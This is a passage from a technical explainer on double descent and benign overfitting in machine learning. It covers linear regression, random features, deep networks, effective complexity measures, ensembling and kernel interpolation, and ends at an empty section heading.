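The error depends on how p compares with n, so if p is fixed and larger than n, collecting more examples moves the model towards the peak. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) works through a case with 1,000 features, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01.

| Training examples | Excess error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
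| 990 | 1.1 |
| 1,010 | 1.1 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Up to 900 examples, new data help because they reveal more of the signal. After that, the growing variance outweighs the shrinking bias, and the error stays above its value at 900 until there are more than 1,050 examples.

Fitting a new example without disturbing the earlier fits means moving the weights only at right angles to all the earlier rows. A new row has a squared length of about 1,000. With 100 examples already in the data, about 900 of this lies outside the span of their rows, so a small change in the weights is enough. With 990 examples, only about 10 lies outside, and correcting the same prediction error requires a change about nine times as large. The errors are also larger by then, because the earlier examples have pushed the weights away from their true values. Once there are more examples than features, the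 model cannot fit every label, and least squares averages the noise instead.

The same peak appears in engineering. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstructed maps of sea-surface temperature at 44,219 locations from a few sensors. They described each map as a mixture of 100 patterns and estimated the amount of each pattern from the sensor readings, so the readings were the data points and the amounts were the parameters. Without regularisation, the error usually spiked at around 100 sensors, and in some set-ups earlier. There was no spike when the readings had no noise and the maps contained nothing beyond the 100 patterns. A ridge-like penalty removed the spike in every set-up. Using as many sensors as patterns is common in this field, but Klishin and colleagues identify it as the worst possible choice.

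Tuning the penalty does not guarantee that more data will help for every data source. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and some labels that are much noisier than others.

### The curve before it had a name

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* named the curve "double descent" and reported that earlier researchers had overlooked it. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* with a list of papers that had already shown it.

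In 1989, Vallet and colleagues trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and showed that the error peaked as the number of examples grew, and that regularisation helped. In 1990, Opper and colleagues proved that in certain settings with very many features, the error falls on both sides of the peak. In 1998, Skurichina and Duin found that adding purely random features could improve a classifier with as many features as examples, as the irrelevant third feature did in the example above. In 2000, Duin published curves for real data, with the number of features on the horizontal axis, that look much like the later ones. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, uses the older name "peaking" for the peak that appears as the number of examples grows.

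Several of these studies also found that the peak depends on the training criterion. Support vector machines, which maximise the margin between classes, improved steadily on the same kind of data. Loog and colleagues agree that the later paper went well beyond minimum-norm regression, since it found the curve in two-layer neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees. The curve was already known in linear models, and the later paper's new claim was that very different methods share it.

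### Curves with several peaks

Some models have more than one threshold. *Triple Descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) studied linear regression on the outputs of P random neurons, each of which receives the same D input numbers. The test error can peak when the number of examples equals D and again when it equals P.

The two peaks arise because each neuron's output has a part that is linear in the input and a part that isn't. The linear parts of all P neurons contain only D independent features, so on their own they would produce a peak at D examples. The non-linear parts behave like extra noise in the features, which acts as a built-in ridge penalty and weakens the peak at D, so that peak stands out only when the labels are very noisy. The peak at P comes from both label noise and the random choice of neurons, so it remains when the labels are clean.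 Adding a penalty or averaging several networks suppresses the peak at P but has little effect on the peak at D.

The data can also create extra peaks. Suppose 60 of 100 examples vary only in the first half of the p features and the other 40 vary only in the second half. The fit then splits into two separate regressions, each with p/2 features. One reaches its threshold when p/2 = 40 and the other when p/2 = 60, so the error peaks at p = 80 and p = 120, but not at p = 100.

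*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for where such peaks can occur, based on the directions in which each example has no variation. The rule also covers data augmentation, because altered copies of the same example depend on one another. In simulations with 100 examples and five copies of each, test error had one peak with the original data and several with the augmented data. It had two peaks with a mixture of real gene-expression data and less varied synthetic samples from a generative model.

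*Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes a ridge regression whose error peaks when there are fewer parameters than examples. Such cases need special structure in the data. Huang and colleagues prove that error peaks only at p = n if every example varies at least a little in every direction and the examples share the same main axes of variation. This holds however much the amount of variation differs between examples.

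## Experiments that vary model size, training time and data

In linear regression with fixed features, a formula gives the height and position of the peak in test error. There is no such formula for neural networks whose features change during training, so researchers have looked for the peak by training models of many sizes and measuring their test error. They found it in several kinds of model, but only under certain conditions, and they disagree about what it means.

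### Random features, networks and forests

Belkin and colleagues, who named double descent, used squared error and almost no regularisation in their experiments. Their first models were linear in N random Fourier features, which are waves like the random cosines in the section on linear models. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits by least squares and took the minimum-norm interpolator when N was above 10,000. As N grew, test error fell and then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the error fell below its earlier minimum. The Gaussian kernel, the limit of infinitely many features, did better than any finite number of them. Photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts gave similar curves.

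The second experiment trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits. Each image has ten target scores, one per class, so there are 40,000 constraints in total. Each hidden neuron adds 795 weights, and the test error peaked near 40,000 weights, or about 50 neurons.

By the same arithmetic, Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network may need a billion weights to interpolate ImageNet, more than many ImageNet networks have. This estimate is probably too high for classification, which only requires the correct class to have the highest score. Zhang and colleagues fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer weights.

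The third experiment used decision trees, which sort inputs into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no questions and predict the average training label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues gave a single tree more and more leaves until it fitted 10,000 digits, then added more fully grown trees and averaged their predictions, which makes a random forest. Test error peaked around when the second tree was added and fell as the forest grew.

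### Why a larger model can be smoother

Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by the norm of the weights. A model with more features can fit the training data exactly in more ways, so the smallest norm among those fits can be lower. For random Fourier features, a small norm means a smooth function, and a smooth function is a good guess for many real data sets. Consistent with this explanation, the measured norm was largest at the threshold and fell steadily after it.

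One experiment uses random ReLU features to fit curves to ten points with one input variable. Both curves pass through all ten points. With 40 features, the curve has a norm of about 695 (after adjusting for the number of features) and swings jaggedly between the points. With 4,000 features, the norm is 159 and the curve looks much smoother.

They also prove a theorem for labels without noise. If the true rule h* has a finite norm in the Gaussian kernel's features, an interpolator h differs from it anywhere in a cube of d dimensions by at most

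A exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) × (norm of h* + norm of h),

where A and B are constants. The minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest bound, which supports choosing it. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for images. With 784 pixels, going from 10,000 examples to 100 million raises (n/log n)^(1/d) only from 1.009 to 1.020.

The explanation also depends on the norm measuring smoothness well. In the earlier example with powers of x, extra features lowered the norm but made a prediction more extreme. For neural networks, Belkin and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with the conjecture that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small norms. For forests, they point to averaging, which makes the combined function smoother than any of the individual jagged trees.

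### Wider networks, longer training and more data

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same curve in networks closer to those used in practice. They varied the width of ResNet18 and of five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the width of transformers that translate German or French. They trained the image networks for up to 4,000 passes through the training images, and in some runs gave a fixed share of those images wrong labels. The table summarises the main settings.

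| Data and network | Wrong labels added | Peak as width grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, plain SGD | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, plain SGD | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| Translation, transformer | None | Yes | No |

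On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the test error of ResNet18 levelled off near the threshold instead of rising. Adding wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak. It also moved the peak towards larger networks, because wrong labels are harder to fit. Data augmentation and extra training examples also moved the peak towards larger networks, because they too make the training set harder to fit.

The CIFAR-100 and translation experiments had a peak even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore think that a mismatch between the model and the true rule causes the peak, and that adding noise is just a way to make the task harder. In their supporting thought experiment, a complicated but fixed formula produces the wrong labels. A perfect classifier could predict every label, so strictly speaking there is no noise, but a network that cannot discover the formula would behave exactly as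 it does with random errors. Omitted features had the same effect in linear regression.

The last column of the table concerns a single network during training. In a wide ResNet18 with 20% wrong labels, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. In a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, test error fell and then rose. In a small network, test error fell throughout. In some cases, test error was lower at the end of training than at the first dip, so stopping when it first rose would have given a worse result.

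Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. For the first 100 epochs, their largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. It then learned the wrong labels as well, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, then fell for the rest of the 100,000 epochs. This second descent did not occur in two smaller networks, even after a million epochs, although they fitted the wrong labels just as well. A perfect fit is therefore not enough to produce a second descent. The networks differed in depth as well as size, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

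According to Kubo and colleagues, Heckel and others attribute the peak during training to different parts of a network learning at different speeds. Each part has its own U-shaped error curve, and the sum of an early U and a late U can have two dips. Kubo and colleagues object that differences in speed don't explain why the network predicts well after it has fitted all the wrong labels.

Nakkiran and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Some translation models had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000, because the larger set brought them close to the threshold. On CIFAR-10, training on four times as many images did not improve convolutional networks in a certain range of widths, though it did improve much narrower and much wider ones.

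### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues put size, training time and data on one scale by defining the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure. This is the largest number of training examples for which the average training error is at most a small threshold, which they set to 0.1. For random Fourier features, it equals the number of features. For a neural network, it increases with training time and decreases when labels are wrong. VC dimension doesn't depend on training time or wrong labels, so it cannot predict where the peak will be.

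Their hypothesis is that any change that increases effective complexity will lower test error if that complexity is sufficiently below or sufficiently above the number of training examples. If the two are about equal, an increase may raise or lower test error.

The hypothesis correctly predicts which way the peak moves. Longer training moves it towards smaller networks, and more data or more label noise moves it towards larger ones. The hypothesis is much weaker at predicting where test error will rise, because Nakkiran and colleagues do not define "sufficiently" or give a rule for choosing ε. They say the width of the critical range depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand. Since error may rise or fall inside that range, widening the range can always account for a rise in an unexpected place.

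Linear regression shows how wide it might have to be. In the previous section's example with 40 training examples and the most useful features first, test error began to rise after 14 features. With independent features, test error rose again once there were about 1.8 features per example, and kept rising however large the model became. Both cases show that the pattern isn't a general law, but they don't refute the hypothesis, which concerns neural networks and "natural" data.

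The definition also counts learning as memorising. A straight-line classifier in the plane has only three parameters, but if a line separates the two classes, the classifier reaches zero training error on any number of examples, so its effective complexity is infinite. Similarly, if 5% of labels are wrong, a network that has learned the true rule and memorised nothing has a training error of 5%, already below the 0.1 threshold.

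### What the horizontal axis measures

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the quantity being increased changes partway along some of these curves. The clearest case is the forest experiment, where the horizontal axis shows the number of leaves in one tree up to the peak and the number of trees after it. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, adding leaves gave a U-shaped or falling error curve, and adding trees only lowered the error. They could move the peak or remove it by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

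Random Fourier features seem to have only one quantity to increase, but Curth and colleagues found two here as well. With more features than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator gives the same predictions as a two-step method:

1. Find the n directions in feature space in which the training inputs vary, without looking at the labels.
2. Fit an ordinary least-squares model with n weights, one for each direction.

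Up to n features, each new feature adds a weight to fit. After that, the number of fitted weights stays at n, and new features only improve the directions those weights apply to. Curth and colleagues varied the number of directions and the number of extra features separately. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as they added directions, and fell as they added extra features. By alternating between the two, they could produce several peaks in test error, including in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

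They then replaced the parameter count with a measure of how a model uses the training labels. Many models predict a weighted sum of those labels, s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ, where the weights s depend on the new input. The *effective number of parameters* is

n × the average of (s₁² + … + sₙ²) over new inputs.

A method that averages the labels of the 10 nearest examples gives each label a weight of 1/10, and the squares of those weights add up to 1/10. Multiplying that sum by the number of training examples gives the method's effective parameters, so with 1,000 examples it has 100. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against effective parameters for forests, boosted trees and Fourier features, the second descent disappeared, leaving U-shaped curves.

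The formulas from the previous section show how this happens. The table uses 100 examples, independent features, a noise variance of 1 and a signal strength of 5.

| Features | Effective parameters | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 900 | 9 |
| 110 | 1,000 | 10.45 |
| 200 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 4.61 |

Past the threshold, the effective number falls as features are added. If q is the effective number divided by n, the excess error is q for the small models and

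5/(1 + q) + q

for the large ones. The second formula is an ordinary trade-off: the first term is the squared bias, which falls as q grows, and the second is the variance, which rises. However, a model with 50 features and one with 200 both have 100 effective parameters, and their errors are 1 and 3.5. The effective number therefore doesn't determine the error by itself.

A more basic problem is that the effective number is the variance of a prediction in different units, because for a fixed set of weights s that variance is the noise variance times s₁² + … + sₙ². Allerbo and Schön (2026) object similarly in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, arguing that the effective number implicitly defines complexity through test error, so double descent disappears by construction. The effective number therefore can't explain why variance falls in large models, though it needs no test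 labels and might help in choosing among models that all fit the training data.

Allerbo and Schön propose a measure of complexity that does not use the labels. They compute the squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs, average this over many pairs, and subtract the result from 1. The complexity is 0 if all inputs have parallel feature vectors, and 1 if every pair is at right angles. For a neural network, they use the features of the neural tangent kernel. These features change during training, so they average over all the training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduced the loss more.

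They repeated the experiments of Belkin and colleagues with this measure, and double descent remained for Fourier features and forests. For Fourier features, this was guaranteed in advance, because the measure always rises with the number of features and so keeps the models in the same order. For N complex waves, the measure's expected value is a constant times (1 − 1/N). At 10,000 features it has reached 99.99% of its limit, so the entire second descent takes place in the last 0.01% of the scale.

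On MNIST, Belkin and colleagues started each network below the interpolation threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, and each network above it from random weights. Allerbo and Schön found that the second descent began exactly at this switch, and concluded that it may well be an artefact of that change. But when they started every network from random weights on CIFAR-10, test error still showed a double descent as the number of hidden neurons grew.

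In the appendix to the original paper, Belkin and colleagues also trained the MNIST networks from random weights at every size. They report that the results varied much more between runs but still clearly showed double descent. The change of starting weights probably sharpened the MNIST curve and may have determined where it turned, but it is unlikely to have created the whole pattern.

The double descent on CIFAR-10 disappeared when Allerbo and Schön plotted error against their complexity measure, because the widest networks were less complex than those near the threshold. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, found something similar with the effective number of parameters. They approximated each training step by a linear update, which let them write a network's predictions as a weighted sum of training labels. In networks trained to tell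 cats from dogs, this number kept rising with width on training images but fell after the threshold on new ones. The evidence from Wilson that larger networks often compress better also suggests that they can be less complex.

Three different measures suggest that a wider network can end up with a simpler function, roughly as Belkin and colleagues proposed. Test error still rises and then falls as width increases. Someone choosing a network can set its width but can't directly set its effective complexity.

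### Averaging several networks

The peak in linear regression comes from variance. The cause is more complex in deep networks, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). Researchers can test directly whether the peak comes from differences between training runs by averaging the predictions of K independently trained networks. For squared error, averaging leaves the bias unchanged and divides by K the part of the variance that comes from random starting weights and the random order of examples. If averaging removes the peak, most of it came from differences between runs.

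Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tried this with five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, after replacing 20% of the labels with random classes. They measured *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. For individual networks trained with SGD, cross-entropy peaked sharply near the threshold.

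Cheng and Spiegel then trained eight networks at each width with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This method adds a small random change to the weights at every step, so they keep moving among settings that fit the data instead of settling on one. It also pulls the weights towards a bell-shaped distribution chosen in advance. They saved ten versions of each network during training and averaged the probabilities from all of them. The average had no pronounced peak.

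When labels are entirely random, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which yields a cross-entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.303. Individual SGD networks near the threshold had a cross-entropy of 8.659, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The average of the sampled networks had a cross-entropy of 2.303. All of these networks were wrong about 90% of the time, so the peak in cross-entropy came from overconfidence in wrong labels rather than from extra mistakes.

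Some improvement was certain, because the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the networks' average cross-entropy. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, their average cross-entropy is 3.5, but the averaged probability of 0.45 has a cross-entropy of 0.8. The large size of the improvement near the threshold, where the networks disagreed most, is the informative result.

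The sampled networks differ from the SGD networks in more than averaging. The pull on the weights acts as a regulariser, and the random changes may prevent a perfect fit. Cheng and Spiegel therefore also averaged ordinary SGD networks. With 20% random labels, averaging 32 or more networks removed the peak in classification error. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 reduced the peak in cross-entropy but didn't remove it.

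These results support variance as a major cause of the peak in networks and show that much of that variance comes from the training procedure. All the networks at a given width were trained on the same wrong labels, so averaging could not remove the variance due to those labels. In minimum-norm regression, by contrast, every run that starts from zero gives the same answer, so averaging runs would change nothing. Nakkiran and colleagues had found earlier that a vote among five networks helped most near the threshold, but in their main test each network had its own random set of wrong labels, which mixed variance from the labels with variance from training.

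Cheng and Spiegel also prove an upper bound that splits the excess test loss into four terms, one of which is the increase in loss from using a single best-fitting network instead of an average over plausible ones. Their experiments suggest that this term is large near the threshold. They did not estimate all the other terms, and the bound may be far from tight, so these results do not show that this term dominates in general.

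### When to expect a peak

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent rarely appears in practice. They point out that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not find it, and suggest regularisation and early stopping as possible reasons. This is compatible with the experiments above, because language models often stop training well short of an exact fit and so never reach the threshold. The absence of a peak in such studies is weak evidence about a network that trains for hundreds of epochs on a small data set.

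The peak is most likely when four conditions hold together.

- **The network can only just fit the training data.** Its training error reaches zero late in training, or almost reaches it. The range of sizes can be narrow, and Belkin and colleagues warn that a study which skips it may wrongly suggest that larger is always better.
- **The labels are noisy or the task is hard for the model.** *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that added noise strengthens the peak, and that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning.
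- **There is little regularisation.** A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak in linear regression, but an arbitrary amount of weight decay may not be enough. Nakkiran and colleagues still found a peak in convolutional networks with weight decay and wrong labels.
- **Training continues to the end.** OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, describes the peak as something that occurs without early stopping or regularisation. There was one exception: ResNet18 on clean CIFAR-100 had a peak even when training stopped at the best moment for each width.

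Someone who meets these conditions can use a larger network, stop training earlier, tune the regularisation or average several networks. Collecting more data may not help at first if the network is slightly above the threshold. In the translation experiments, more data always helped when training stopped at the best point. These recommendations come from models that predict labels or translations. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators, which a later section covers.

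## When fitting noisy labels exactly is harmless and when it costs accuracy

When all features have equal variance, as in the earlier regression formulas, label noise does little harm once features far outnumber examples, but by then the minimum-norm interpolator has also lost most of the signal. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when the interpolator can keep the signal while fitting the noise adds little test error. In *benign overfitting*, the model fits every noisy label, yet its test error approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows.

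### Hiding noise in unimportant directions

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Each label is the sum of one feature, which has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and noise with variance σ². Another 100,000 features, each with variance 0.0001, are unrelated to the label.

The 100,000 weak features of one example form a vector with a squared length of about 10. The weak-feature vectors of two different examples have a dot product of only about 0.03, so they are almost at right angles. Adding a tenth of one training example's vector to the weights raises the prediction on that example by 1 but changes the prediction on any other example by only about 0.003. Fitting the noise in all 1,000 labels this way makes 1,000 small random changes to the prediction on a new example, whose sum has a variance of about 0.01σ².

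The strong feature keeps nearly all its weight. The weak vectors are almost at right angles and have similar lengths, so they add roughly 10 to each diagonal entry of ΦΦᵀ and little elsewhere. A ridge penalty of 10 on the strong feature would do the same, shrinking its weight from 1 to 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) calls this self-induced regularisation. Unlike implicit bias, it depends on the data as well as the training procedure.

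### Effective ranks

Real features are usually correlated, but we can always describe the inputs by perpendicular directions along which they vary without correlation. Let the variances in these directions be λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on, and set aside the k largest. Bartlett and colleagues define two *effective ranks* for the remaining directions:

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)/λₖ₊₁,

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)²/(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

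If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If they are 1, ½ and ½, then rₖ is 2 and Rₖ is about 2.7.

Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

σ²(k*/n + n/Rₖ*)

to the test error. The first part is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from n examples, and the second is the cost of storing the noise in all the other directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove this as a lower bound as well as an upper bound, so a large Rₖ* is necessary for benign overfitting and not just helpful. If k* is not small compared with n, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

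In the example, r₀ is 11, which is far below n, while r₁ and R₁ are both 100,000. So k* is 1, and the noise term is σ²(1/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.011σ².

To keep the signal, the total variance of the weak directions must also be small compared with n times the variance of the strong ones, because that total acts as the ridge penalty. Bartlett and colleagues bound the error from lost signal by a multiple of √(r₀/n), which is about 0.1 in the example. *Deep learning* gives a sharper bound that treats strong and weak directions separately and comes to about 0.0001.

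The next table changes the weak directions and leaves everything else as it was, again ignoring constants.

| Weak directions | Variance of each | Noise term | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.011σ² | 0.0001 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.5σ² | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.011σ² | 0.25 |

The second row has the same total variance as the first, but in only 2,000 directions. The weak vectors of different examples therefore overlap much more, with dot products of about 0.2, so fitting one label disturbs the predictions elsewhere. For these 2,000 directions, the exact formula for equal variances gives about σ², twice the estimate of 0.5σ². In the third row, fitting the noise disturbs other predictions as little as in the first, but the weak directions act as a penalty of 1,000 and halve the strong weight.

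Benign overfitting therefore requires many more weak directions than examples, and the total variance of those weak directions must be well below n. The true rule must also depend mainly on the strong directions, because the interpolator recovers little of any signal in the weak ones. With 100,000 equal weak directions and 1,000 examples, it recovers only about 1% of that signal.

### A narrow range in infinite dimensions

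If there are infinitely many directions and the data source stays fixed, these requirements pull against each other. The variances have to fall slowly to make Rₖ large, but quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances proportional to

1/(i^α · ln(i + 1)^β)

for the i-th direction. Overfitting is then benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1, so it is not benign for α = 1.01. Even in the benign case, k* is about n/ln n, so the noise term shrinks only as fast as σ²/ln n. Going from a thousand examples to a million halves it.

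The range is much wider when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. For example, the original variances may fall exponentially if every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance, which measurement noise in the inputs might produce. The total extra variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If it is too small, the original variances are large by comparison in many directions, and k* becomes large.

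The theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent components without heavy tails. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gives a sufficient condition for benign overfitting that allows heavy-tailed inputs, as long as they are not too often close to zero. For very wide neural networks, Bartlett and colleagues note that the variances of the neural tangent kernel's features can fall slowly enough. But the theorem does not apply to these features because they do not come from independent components.

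### Classification, neural networks and attention

The linear classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample can fit every wrong label and still predict almost perfectly. Each input combines a weak signal with a long noise vector, and the classifier's weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, the signal in a new example contributes 3.2 towards the true label, compared with 4 if all the labels were correct. The training noise vectors in the weights add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier gets the true label wrong about 0.08% of the time. On a training example with a wrong label, the example's own noise vector is also in the weights and contributes 32 towards the wrong label, which outweighs the signal.

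This works because there are 1,000 noise coordinates for every training example. With 100 per example, the random contribution has a standard deviation of 3.2, and the classifier gets 16% of new examples wrong. The random contribution does less harm in classification than in regression, because only the sign of a classifier's output matters. With 1,000 coordinates per example, its variance is a tenth of the squared signal, but it changes fewer than one prediction in a thousand.

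Proofs for two-layer networks also need high-dimensional inputs. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) describes a result by Frei and colleagues that such networks can fit noisy labels and have close to the lowest possible test error on certain data sources, if the number of examples is at most about the number of input dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter requirement from Kornowski and colleagues, for data where the true label is always the same and some training labels are flipped. With n training examples, overfitting is benign in that setting if the number of dimensions is at least about n² log n, which is about 7 million for 1,000 examples, but in one dimension the wrong labels cause a lasting loss of accuracy.

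Other researchers have also found benign overfitting, under suitable conditions, in transformers, whose attention layers combine the parts of an input using weights that depend on the input itself. However, Karhadkar and colleagues note that almost all the work on neural networks concerns data with many more dimensions than examples. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition because it has far more training images than numbers per image.

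### Interpolators that minimise other norms

Gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights, but other optimisers can minimise other norms. In some settings, Adam finds the interpolator whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible. The ℓₚ norm is the p-th root of the sum of |w|ᵖ over all weights, and it approaches the largest absolute weight as p goes to infinity. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proved that overfitting can be benign for every ℓₚ norm with p above 1.

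Their theorem assumes independent input coordinates without heavy tails, N weak coordinates of equal variance s², and a true rule that uses only the strong coordinates. (A more general version drops the last two assumptions.) If we write ≪ for "much smaller than" and the number of strong coordinates is small, the conditions are

s²N ≪ n ≪ N for the sum of squares,

s²N² ≪ n ≪ N for the largest weight.

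The example with 100,000 weak features meets the first condition, because s²N is 10 and n is 1,000, but not the second, because s²N² is a million. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee. If σ is 1, a rough calculation shows that the weak features are numerous enough to fit every label with weights no larger than about 0.05. An interpolator that keeps its largest weight as small as possible therefore gives the strong feature a weight of at most about 0.05 instead of 1. It loses most of the signal, even though overfitting the same data can be benign with a different optimiser.

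The ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, is an exception. With suitable Gaussian inputs, overfitting is benign for it, although the excess error falls only as σ²/log(d/n), where d is the number of features. Barzilai and Shamir show that this depends on the inputs being Gaussian. In their counterexample, every input is plus or minus a constant, and there are enough features for every possible pattern of signs to appear among them. The strong weight in the interpolator with the smallest ℓ₁ norm then minimises the largest remaining error on a training example instead of the average squared error. A few extreme noise values therefore determine the fit, and for a suitable kind of noise the excess error is at least σ² ln(n)/9 with probability at least one fifth.

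The counterexample needs more than 2n · 2ⁿ features for n examples, or over 10³² for 100 examples, so it limits what can be proved in general more than it describes real data. But Barzilai and Shamir also ran a small simulation with 75 examples and 2,000 cosine features, where the ℓ₁ interpolator was clearly worse than the interpolators that minimise the sum of squared weights or the largest absolute weight.

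*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) covers every ℓ_q norm with 1 < q < ∞, and one version of its theorem requires only mild limits on how heavy the tails of the inputs are. The paper also describes an earlier result for a true rule that uses a single feature. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm suits such a rule because it favours solutions with few non-zero weights, but it also concentrates the noise in a few features, where it does more harm, and the excess error falls only as σ²/log n. With n² features and q slightly above 1, the excess error is close to σ²/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

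Muthukumar and colleagues avoid this compromise by first estimating the signal with a method that selects a few features. They then fit what remains of each label exactly, using the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the noise over all the features. In the sparse linear model they study, this method achieves the best rate of test error possible for any interpolator.

### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

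In many problems the number of dimensions stays the same as data accumulate, and fitting noisy labels exactly then often has a lasting cost. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, shows this most simply. Suppose there are two classes and 10% of all labels are wrong at random. With enough data, the nearest training example almost always has the same true label as the new input. The prediction then disagrees with the new example's label when exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which has a probability of

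0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

The best possible rule always predicts the true label, so it disagrees with the noisy one 10% of the time. More data neither close nor widen the gap between this error rate and that of the nearest-neighbour rule. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that the nearest-neighbour rule's error in the limit of infinite data is never more than twice the lowest possible error.

Mallinar and colleagues call this *tempered* overfitting. They classify methods by their expected test error as the training set grows without limit. In benign overfitting, the error approaches the lowest possible value. In tempered overfitting, it approaches a higher but finite value. In *catastrophic* overfitting, it grows without limit for regression, or approaches the error rate of random guessing for classification.

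They then found that a kernel's category again depends on how fast the variances λᵢ of its features fall. The table gives the limit of the test error, including the noise in new labels, for kernel interpolators without a ridge penalty.

| Variance in the i-th direction | Example | Limit of the test error | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i · (log i)^α), α > 1 | No well-known kernel | σ² | Benign |
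| 1/i^α, α > 1 | Laplace kernel | ασ² | Tempered |
| 1/i^(log i) or faster | Gaussian kernel | Infinite | Catastrophic |

The effective ranks explain the middle row. If the variances fall as 1/i^α, then rₖ is about k/(α − 1), so k* grows in proportion to n and the term k*/n does not shrink as n grows. With any fixed positive ridge penalty, the test error approaches σ² for all of these kernels.

The Laplace kernel is exp(−|x − z|/w), where w sets its width. In d dimensions its variances fall with α = 1 + 1/d, so the predicted excess error is σ²/d. The variances of the kernel for very wide ReLU networks fall at the same rate when the inputs lie on a sphere. The Gaussian kernel's variances fall faster than any power of i. In simulations with pure noise as labels, the Gaussian kernel's test error eventually grew with the number of examples, though this took more examples in higher dimensions.

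These predictions come from a formula that physicists and machine-learning theorists derived without a full proof, and it treats the kernel's features as if they were Gaussian. Simulations with Gaussian features matched the limit ασ² closely. For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, we can check it by hand. With many data points, the interpolator is almost a straight line between each pair of neighbours. At a fraction t of the way between them, the noise in the prediction has variance

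(t² + (1 − t)²)σ²,

which averages 2σ²/3. The formula gives an excess error of σ². It puts the kernel in the right category, but overestimates the cost by half.

### Measurements on deep networks

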